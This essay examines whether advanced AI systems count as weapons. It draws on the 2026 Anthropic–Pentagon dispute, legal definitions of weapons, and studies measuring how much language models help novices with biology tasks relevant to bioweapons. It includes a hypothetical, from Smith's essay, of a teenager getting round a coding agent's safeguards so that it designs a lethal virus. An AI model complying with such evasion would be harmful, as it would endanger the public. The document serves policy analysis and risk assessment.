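# Whether AI systems count as weapons, and whether regulation should target capabilities, physical processes or information

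## The claim that AI is a weapon, and the main replies

Most governments control weapons more tightly than other goods. Some writers argue that the most capable AI systems are weapons, or soon will be, and that governments should control them as weapons. Others reply that AI systems only produce information, and that governments should instead control the laboratories, materials and machines people use to make weapons.

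A contract dispute in the United States brought this argument to a wide public in early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to yield, and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement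 from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that current systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which Congress had created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Courts have since reached different results under two statutes. In August the California court held the designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",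 as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Both cases concerned a supplier's power to interfere with software the military relied on, and neither court had to decide whether Claude is a weapon. But the dispute led several commentators to ask why a private firm should set terms for a technology that its own makers compare with nuclear weapons, and then why anyone at all is allowed to use it.

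### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. To make Claude, a large language model, its developer ran a training process over an enormous quantity of text. The process adjusted a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the program could continue a text or answer a question well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

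A developer's control over a model depends largely on where the file is kept. Most customers never receive it. They send requests to a data centre, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the military's requests to the models it supplied for defence work, could not alter or shut down a model after delivery, and could hold the department to the two limits only by contract. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights remain in the file after delivery, and the appeals court's majority pointed to restrictions of that kind. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall them afterwards.

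A model by itself returns output, such as text, computer code or an image. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program carries it out by running the code, sending the email or placing the order. The program then returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. A person may approve each step or none of them.

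### Smith's two arguments

In early March 2026, Noah Smith published *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* in Noahpinion, his newsletter on economics and politics. He argues for treating AI as a weapon, with one argument about the companies and another about the public.

Smith's argument about the companies begins with the state's monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat the army, he reasons, the government could no longer make laws, defend the country or keep people safe. This is why, in his account, an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb, which could destroy a city before the military could intervene. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect the most advanced systems to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and many expect them to be more powerful still. Smith therefore sees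 a company that insists on full control of such a system as claiming a right to private nuclear weapons. He expects any state, democratic or not, to try to take control of the technology once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He reaches this conclusion although he dislikes the administration's methods and calls Amodei a friend. Some of his readers disagreed, and one replied that the state's monopoly on force is irrelevant in a country of laws, because law and constitutional rights limit what the government may do with it.

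Smith's argument about the public holds even if AI could not overpower an army. He thinks it made little sense to call AI itself a weapon when a chatbot could teach people to do harm or talk them into it, but a person still had to carry it out. In the months before he wrote, however, agents had become reliable over longer and more complicated tasks. Smith builds on an earlier essay by Amodei, who observed that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that society has been fairly safe because few people with the motive have had the ability. Amodei feared that a "genius in everyone's pocket" would supply it. Smith thinks this fear is too modest, since an agent might do the work as well as explain it. He imagines a teenager named Eric who gets round a coding agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and find a laboratory that will make the virus and post him a sample. His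 other examples include agents that crash cars, turn industrial robots on people, or send military units false reports of an attack.

Smith then compares agents with guns, tanks and cars. He argues that agents will soon be more powerful than any gun, and far more powerful than the tanks that the public may not own. A driver can also kill a crowd, but he says almost anyone may own a car because regulating cars like guns would devastate the economy. He grants that agents promise similar economic gains, but suspects that the real reason for inaction is that nobody has yet used one to commit a massacre. Few people, he recalls, saw airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001. An attack seems extremely likely to him because people eventually use every technology to cause destruction. Until then, he writes, the whole public has these weapons with "no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized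 control".

Smith does not say which of those three he would introduce. A reader asked him what regulation would stop Eric while letting everyone else keep the productivity gains, and said they had thought about it for a year without finding a good answer.

### Thompson's argument about the company

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, had reached a similar view of Anthropic a few days before Smith, who quotes him at length. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson starts from the premise that law counts for little unless someone has the power to enforce it. He then considers what follows from taking literally Amodei's remark, made in January 2026, that selling advanced AI chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

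Thompson compares AI to nuclear weapons, which limit what other countries can do to their owner. The United States could bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea. To the extent that AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, Thompson argues, a company that builds it is building a power base that could rival the US military. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Thompson therefore concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

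This argument is conditional, and Thompson says current models are obviously not that powerful. He also says he would like Anthropic to survive as an American champion. He accepts the more familiar argument about democratic accountability too, but treats it as separate. Readers disagreed sharply about what he was recommending. Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, called it a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber (2026) read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations.

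Thompson and Smith disagree about public access to AI. Thompson opposes any attempt to confine AI to a few responsible owners. He expects the best defence against AI to be more AI, and concludes that open models make the world safer. So he uses the nuclear comparison against a company that wants independence from the state, but does not extend it to public access, even though governments allow hardly anybody to have nuclear weapons.

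In November 2026, a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced models in urging the appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, faced the same challenge in March. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson (not the Thompson who writes Stratechery) asked him why private firms should build something like a nuclear weapon for profit when US law forbids them to build a real one. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, so society has to decide which products may leave the factory. He cited Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, on tests of how much a model understands about nuclear weapons.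 Anthropic uses the tests to keep that understanding out of what it releases. Amodei has used both kinds of comparison in one sentence, likening AI's effect on policy to that of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and to that of the industrial revolution on economic and social life.

### The reply beneath Smith's essay

Among the comments on Noahpinion, one reader put the opposing case in a single paragraph that begins "AI isn't a weapon". It contains four separate claims:

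1. The output of an AI cannot kill anyone. People can use AI to control weapons, but the output does no violence of its own.
2. Chips and aircraft can serve violence too, and the law does not regulate them as weapons. The chips in a phone would work in a weapons system, and even after 11 September anyone with the money can buy a plane capable of destroying a building.
3. Nuclear knowledge is free. Anyone who wants to know how to make a nuclear bomb can find out without an AI.
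4. Governments regulate the physical process of making a weapon and leave information alone. An AI may be able to explain how to manufacture a virus, but nobody can make one without a laboratory.

The reader added that Amodei could not become a dictator without physical weapons, because the military could cut the power lines to his data centres.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether an output can do harm depends on what happens between the output and its effect on the world, and other readers immediately discussed this. One wrote that if a person can tell an agent to crash some cars or blow up a gas plant, "it's a weapon, period". Another comment in the thread answered that the plant might have a human operator who checks commands, or mechanical limits that rule out the destructive settings, and suggested requiring two models to approve any dangerous request. The analogy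 with chips and aircraft holds only as far as those products resemble a model that can write its own next command. A researcher can check the remaining two claims, which concern public knowledge and existing law. The claim about existing law also relies on an unstated step from what governments regulate now to what they ought to regulate.

A commenter who works in immunology research supported the point about laboratories. The commenter wrote that Eric and his agent might manage to design a virus, but robotics lags far behind AI, so a laboratory able to make it would need human staff. The laboratory would also need to meet the highest level of biological containment, which brings tight government control, and the materials for synthesising viruses are heavily regulated.

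In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel likens AI to industrialisation rather than to a single weapon. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued for controls on the physical steps that lead to a biological weapon.

### What a rule can attach to

A government that wants to prevent the harms Smith describes can aim a rule at three different objects.

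Physical controls restrict materials, equipment, facilities or the making of physical things, such as through government oversight of high-containment laboratories. Information controls restrict who may publish, transfer or receive knowledge, data, software or model weights, such as by requiring a company to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad. Capability controls apply to a model because of what it can do, or because of a proxy for that, such as the amount of computation used to train it. A law might require developers to test every model above a certain amount of training computation before releasing it.

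In Eric's case, capability control would apply first, to the developer, who would have to find out before release whether the model can help design a dangerous virus and perhaps withhold the model if it can. Information control would limit Eric's access to the model or its answers. Physical control would apply last, to the laboratory that receives his order.

In practice, controls on capabilities, physical processes and information overlap. An export licence required only for the weights of very capable models controls information, but the model's capability determines whether it applies. Limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei supports, are physical controls meant to slow the growth of a capability. The two restrictions at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War fit none of the three categories, since they were contract terms on how one customer could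 use a model it already had.

Whether AI is a weapon is a separate question from what a rule should attach to, but Smith and his critic both go straight from the first to the second. In his title, Smith goes from "AI is a weapon" to regulating it like one, while his critic goes from "AI isn't a weapon" to regulating only physical production. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, thinks it too obvious to argue about that AI is risky in general, as are electricity, aviation, pharmaceuticals and teenage drivers. He finds it hard to say "where the risk attaches", and whether a proposed law is aimed at that point.

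Someone can accept Smith's whole description of agents and still believe the laboratory is the best place to stop Eric. A person who thinks a model is no more a weapon than a phone chip may still want its developer to test it before release, much as regulators require for new medicines.

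## How law decides what counts as a weapon

Law has no single definition of a weapon. Legislators, treaty negotiators and armed forces each define the term to suit their own rules, using four tests between them: what the maker designed a thing to do, what its holder wants it for, how somebody uses it, and whether a government has put it on a list. An artillery shell is a weapon under all four tests, but whether an AI system is one depends on the test.

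### Design, purpose, use and listing

Under a design test, a thing is a weapon if its maker built it to injure people or destroy property. The US Air Force defines a weapon as a device "designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people", or to do the equivalent to property. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) collects this definition and several others from military manuals. Treaty drafters use the same approach. An international protocol forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) notes that the drafters set no limit on a laser's power or any other technical feature. The ban does not cover laser rangefinders, which might damage eyes but are not designed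 to.

Design is little help in classifying germs and poisons, since the same bacterium can go into a vaccine or a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has 185 member states, therefore uses purpose as its test. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members promise never to hold biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test. In the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees it, toxic chemicals count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and riot control by police. Quantity matters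 because it is measurable evidence of purpose. A clinic can justify holding a few milligrams of a toxin, but not a drum of it. Both treaties also apply a design test to hardware, such as munitions built to spread germs or poisons.

Before the First World War, states adopted a narrower rule that banned poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. It failed when Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, the wording allowed.

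Under a use test, an ordinary object becomes a weapon when somebody uses it as one, as when a driver aims a car at a pedestrian. For software, the best-known wording comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. It defines cyber weapons as cyber tools "used, designed, or intended" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, according to *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. Meeting any one of the three conditions is enough, so a program that nobody designed to do harm can still qualify once someone uses it to cause such harm. Austria adopted almost the same words in its official position in 2024.

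The simplest test is whether an item appears on a list. The US State Department administers the Munitions List, and exporting anything on it requires permission. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* explains that the controls also cover "defense services" and technical data directly related to a listed item. The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of dual-use goods, which may also need an export licence, but being on that list does not make something a weapon.

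### Weapons review and the dispute over code

Governments are also supposed to examine weapons before fielding them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as keeping an AI system under direct human control. More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States does not belong but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

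The Protocol does not define "weapon". Buchan reports wide agreement that it means an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. "Means of warfare" is a wider category that also includes equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. Buchan places two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, in this category. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups and Gospel picks out buildings, but human analysts check the suggestions and officers decide whether to strike. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the category. The distinction between weapons and means of warfare matters most for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. A material change to an existing system can also make it count as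 new and require another review. In one of Buchan's examples, a military has to review a program again after modifying it from passively guarding the military's own network to pursuing intruders into theirs.

Lawyers disagree about whether computer code can be a weapon. The Tallinn Manual's experts all treated malware as one. Biller and Schmitt disagree, even though Schmitt edited the manual. They surveyed the ways weapons do damage, including heat, radiation, poison and disease, and found that every weapon harms its target directly, with nothing else having to act in between. By this test, a mobile phone used to set off a roadside bomb is not a weapon, though the bomb is. They argue that code is only a set of instructions, and that the target machine does the damage by following them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast, fails their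 test. They would instead classify some cyber operations as methods of warfare, which Article 36 also covers.

In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), William Boothby takes the opposite view, that the critical factor is the resulting injury or damage. Biller and Schmitt's distinction is hard to maintain, because they count biological agents as acting directly even though a virus makes people ill by getting their cells to carry out its genetic instructions. Some governments go further than Boothby's wording requires and treat the deletion of data or a loss of function as enough for an attack, so for them software that does only virtual harm can be a weapon.

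The commenters under Smith's essay had the same argument. The critic who wrote that an AI's output cannot kill anyone took a position close to Biller and Schmitt's. Boothby's view is close to that of the reader who called a destructive agent "a weapon, period".

### Three AI systems under the four tests

The table shows how the tests apply to a general-purpose chatbot, a general-purpose agent whose user has told it to attack a computer network, and a small model built to pick out targets for an armed drone. The purpose test applies by analogy, because the two conventions cover only germs, toxins, chemicals and the hardware for delivering them.

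| Test | General chatbot | Agent told to attack a network | Targeting model for a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No | No, though malware it writes may be | Yes, as part of the drone |
| Purpose | No, for nearly all users | Yes, for this user | Yes |
| Use | Only if someone does harm with it, and even then doubtful | Yes, if the attack injures or damages; Biller and Schmitt disagree | Yes, once it guides an attack |
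| Listing | No, though some answers may be controlled data | No | Probably |

The chatbot's developer built it to answer questions, and most people who use it have peaceful reasons. But it is easy to move such a model from one job to another. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that a model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that handles customer support could analyse intelligence. Quantity helps show what a toxin is for, but it doesn't help with a model, because a hospital and an army can hold the same file and neither needs a second copy to put it to a worse use.

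The chatbot's entry under listing is not clear-cut, because a program that is not on the Munitions List can still write a document that is subject to it. The Law Reform Institute had a specialist in the list's rules help test models from four leading American developers. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon.

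Under the use test, whether the agent is a weapon depends on its instructions. The same model, with the same weights, might repair one company's software and later attack another company. It would be a weapon only during the attack, and only if the attack was likely to injure people or damage objects. Merely copying files would not qualify, and the Tallinn experts could not agree on how much loss of function amounts to damage. The manual's definition also belongs to the law of armed conflict. If an ordinary criminal gave the agent the same instruction, a prosecutor could apply laws against hacking without calling anything a weapon.

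The targeting model comes closest to being a weapon on every test, though definitions differ on which components count. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile must cover any targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. The US Navy's definition includes the components a weapon needs to operate. An Army definition from 1979 includes only components that themselves injure or damage, which might exclude a targeting model. The targeting model can also do the fewest things of any system in the table, and such models can be tiny. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware.

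The answers differ because each test depends on a different person's decision. The design test depends on the maker, the purpose test on the holder, the use test on whoever acts, and the listing test on officials who drew up their categories earlier. These people mostly want the same thing from a missile, but a general model has one maker and perhaps hundreds of millions of users, who want different things from it and can change their minds between requests.

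Gupta and Reddie propose a definition that would avoid this dependence on intentions. They would call an AI system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to do harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or materially help someone cause it. A model that could design new pathogens would count, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed heavy retraining to find military targets. The definition would cover some general chatbots and agents, as Smith wants. It would also cover much else, because Gupta and Reddie include systems that give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", such as those for logistics and intelligence analysis. They base their approach on the role of effects in the law of armed conflict. But that law mostly governs how armies fight, and doesn't settle who may own a general-purpose product in peacetime.

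### What follows from the label

The consequences of calling something a weapon depend on which law applies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Members must enforce this ban on everyone within their territory and must not help anyone else make such weapons. Putting an item on the Munitions List is much less restrictive, because a company may still make and sell it but needs a licence to export it. Article 36 requires the states bound by it to review new weapons for their armed forces.

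The weapon label can also affect whether malware may pass through a neutral country. A 1907 convention forbids countries at war from moving munitions across neutral territory. A majority of the Tallinn experts thought this applied to malware passing through a neutral country's cables, even if only some of its data went that way. The others compared malware to telegrams, which the same convention does not require neutral states to block. Biller and Schmitt consider the telegram comparison more realistic, and report that the US military's law-of-war manual adopted it in 2016.

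In the United States, classifying an AI system as a weapon might even protect its owner. The Second Amendment guarantees a right "to keep and bear Arms", and in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this right extends to all "bearable arms", "even those that were not in existence at the time of the founding". *Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025), published on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, relies on these words to argue that citizens could own future weapons for use against hostile robots. In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, Terzian goes further and argues that robotic weapons could themselves become protected arms, even though nobody would carry them by hand. He thinks they are not protected yet.

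Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of the AI chip company Extropic, has discussed a "Second Amendment for AI". According to *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview on Reason's website, he wants to keep the most advanced AI beyond the control of any single company or government. The analogy is that citizens with their own powerful AI would be a check on the state, as armed citizens are said to be. This is a proposal about what rights people ought to have, and current law may not support it. A court would first have to accept that a file of model weights is an arm that a person can bear. *Heller* also left room for bans on "dangerous and unusual weapons", so comparing AI to a nuclear bomb would hurt the owner's case. But if the government argued in court that a model was a weapon, it would concede part of what the owner needed to prove.

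A statute's label may not settle whether the Second Amendment covers an object. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear two challenges to bans on AR-15-type rifles (Turley, 2026, *"Well Regulated" But Not Well Read*). In a brief filed in September, Bartolomucci, Schaerr and Miller (2026) ask whether a legislature can exclude a gun from the word "Arms" simply by defining it as an "assault weapon". If it cannot, it presumably cannot bring a chatbot under the amendment by calling it a weapon either.

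### Defining an "AI weapon" for a treaty

Governments have spent years discussing limits on autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition. *Warfare* (2026) gives a common one, which covers weapon systems that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. Autonomous weapons are a different category from weapons that use AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that air-defence systems can be autonomous while running on simple rules, and that an AI system that only advises a human decision-maker is not an autonomous weapon.

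Small changes in a definition's wording have large effects on what it covers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that, according to critics, the definition the United States has submitted to the UN would cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition requires a system to expand its own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude most systems that armies have or will soon have. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour instead. They would apply extra oversight to any military system that needs machine learning to work and whose machine-learning part helps to decide, or advises on, the use of lethal force. Researchers were still proposing new approaches in November 2026, in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

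A treaty on "AI weapons" in general would be harder still. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that compliance would be hard to verify, because algorithms leave few physical traces, whereas inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction.

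Some AI systems are clearly weapons, even if the boundary is unclear. A system built to find and destroy targets is a weapon on any ordinary understanding, and telling it apart from civilian software may be no harder than telling a germ weapon from vaccine research. Industrial-age treaties restricted exploding bullets and poison gas without restricting chemistry. The ICRC likewise wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC 2026, a working paper for UN talks in August and September) and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. In June, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to open treaty negotiations at a review conference later in the year.

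A treaty on these lines could cover the drone's targeting model, but it would not apply to Smith's teenager, Eric, whose agent was built to write software and who is not on a battlefield.

### Strict control without the label

A government worried about Eric does not need to prove that his agent is a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers much more than chemical weapons. Under the convention, a factory that produces a dangerous chemical as an unavoidable by-product of lawful work does not count as a weapons plant if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of its output and the factory is subject to declaration and inspection. American nuclear secrecy law also covers information as well as bombs.

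The US government has already restricted general AI models in this way, without having to put any of them on the Munitions List. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use exports, imposed a licence requirement on foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. The company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A week after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for one of the models, Mythos 5.

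## From a model's answer to a biological weapon: the steps in between

The critic who commented on Smith's essay conceded that an AI might explain how to manufacture a virus, but said that nobody could make one without a laboratory. A laboratory is necessary, but far from sufficient. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to carry out the main steps of building a harmless virus. Only nine succeeded. About half could consult the best AI models of the time, and they succeeded no more often than the rest. Yet novices with models of the same generation do several times better on written biology problems than novices without them, and models have improved a great deal since.

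### Five stages and what they need

Making and using a biological weapon involves roughly five stages, which require different mixes of information, practical skill, materials and equipment.

| Stage | What it involves | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an agent and a way to make and use it | Information and judgement |
| Acquisition | Getting starting material, supplies and a place to work | Materials, equipment and money |
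| Production | Making enough of the agent | Tacit knowledge, equipment and materials |
| Testing | Checking that the product works | Tacit knowledge, equipment and information |
| Release | Exposing people to it | Information, equipment and some tacit knowledge |

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives examples such as recognising the slight visual cues that show how a reaction is going, or knowing the parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down. A chatbot can supply information but not materials, and it can teach a manual skill only as far as words and pictures allow. Anthropic argues that a chatbot is still more useful than a manual or a website, because it can sort reliable information from unreliable and help someone who gets stuck halfway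 through.

The stages that need materials have become easier for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Anthropic points to cheaper made-to-order DNA, standardised laboratory kits and easy access to ordinary equipment. Such things used to be hard to get, which acted as a "passive" defence. In Smith's story, a teenager named Eric pays someone else to do most of the laboratory work, so the story depends heavily on the screening of DNA orders and the spread of automated laboratories.

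### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a would-be attacker has to succeed at every stage. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances at the five stages, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages went well:

chance of success = planning × acquisition × production × testing × release

Every number in the table below is invented. The numbers show how the multiplication works and are not estimates of any real risk.

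| Stage | No model | Model helps with planning only | Model helps at four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Acquisition | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Production | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Testing | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All five** | **0.06%** | **0.12%** | **0.81%** |

Without a model, this attacker has 6 chances in 10,000, mostly because production is so difficult. A chatbot that doubles the chance of a good plan also doubles the overall chance, but only to 12 in 10,000. Even if the attacker were certain to succeed at the four stages other than production, the overall chance would be only 2 per cent. If production were impossible, advice on planning would make no difference, and the critic's argument assumes that production is nearly impossible.

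A control also reduces the overall chance of success in proportion to its effect on a single stage. If suppliers' checks halve the chance of acquiring the materials, they halve the overall chance, whichever column one starts from. A safeguard that stops a model from answering, and so halves the chance of a good plan, has the same effect. Together, the two would leave a quarter of the original risk. An attacker's need for a laboratory is therefore no reason to put every control there. A government would do better to compare how much each control reduces the chance of success with the burden it places on everyone else.

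In the last column, the model's sustained advice helps at every stage except release. No stage's chance of success more than triples, but the overall chance rises by a factor of 13.5, from 6 to 81 in 10,000. Multiplying the chances is still correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from a small improvement at one stage that the model helps only a little overall.

The example also assumes a single attempt, but real people can try again. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of success at each try has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, if the tries are independent and nothing interrupts them. An adviser who can explain why the last try failed may help such a person more than one who writes a good plan. The stages are not independent either, since a group with a trained microbiologist will tend to do better at both production and testing. The table gives the chance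 for only one attacker. If chatbots made the project look feasible to more people, the number of successes could rise even if each person's chance stayed the same.

### Written tests and planning trials

The first experiments tested only planning. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each published a trial that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' attack plans, and OpenAI found gains too small to be statistically significant. Both trials used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

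By 2025, models were answering practical questions about virology better than most specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and many of its questions include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the correct ones. Experts scored only about 22 per cent on average, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists, even within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, scored 58 per cent, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

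Such scores measure part of what an attacker would need. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the text-only questions, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The format also differs from a beginner's situation because someone has already identified the problem, described it in technical language and listed the possible answers.

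Anthropic's 2025 trial came closer to a real attempt. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans using a detailed scoring guide. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic regards such trials as imperfect substitutes for real attempts, because a written plan is little evidence of practical skill, access to materials or persistence. But the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education, so it released the model with extra protections.

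In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a broader comparison. Their novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to several language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

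That study was fairly small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, alternately with and without models, and another 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the computing tasks. Participants knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact size of the difference uncertain, though only a large bias could produce a fourfold difference. Participants did all the tasks on paper or on a computer, so the results apply to planning and design, and the study did not test production.

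### The trial in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in 2024 in which eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but all eight did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people had suggested, and then helped pay for a much larger study.

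Hong and colleagues ran the 153-person trial between late June and late August 2025. They recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. The researchers set a goal for each of five tasks but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

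The main measure was whether a participant completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Several secondary results favoured the models. People who had them succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without. Those with models also reached that goal about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had got that far. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned,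 and estimated that having a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would complete the central tasks. Few in either group did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A modest effect at each stage could still matter. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five stages, overall success would be more than five times as likely. No such cumulative effect appeared across the three central tasks, but the numbers were too small to rule one out.

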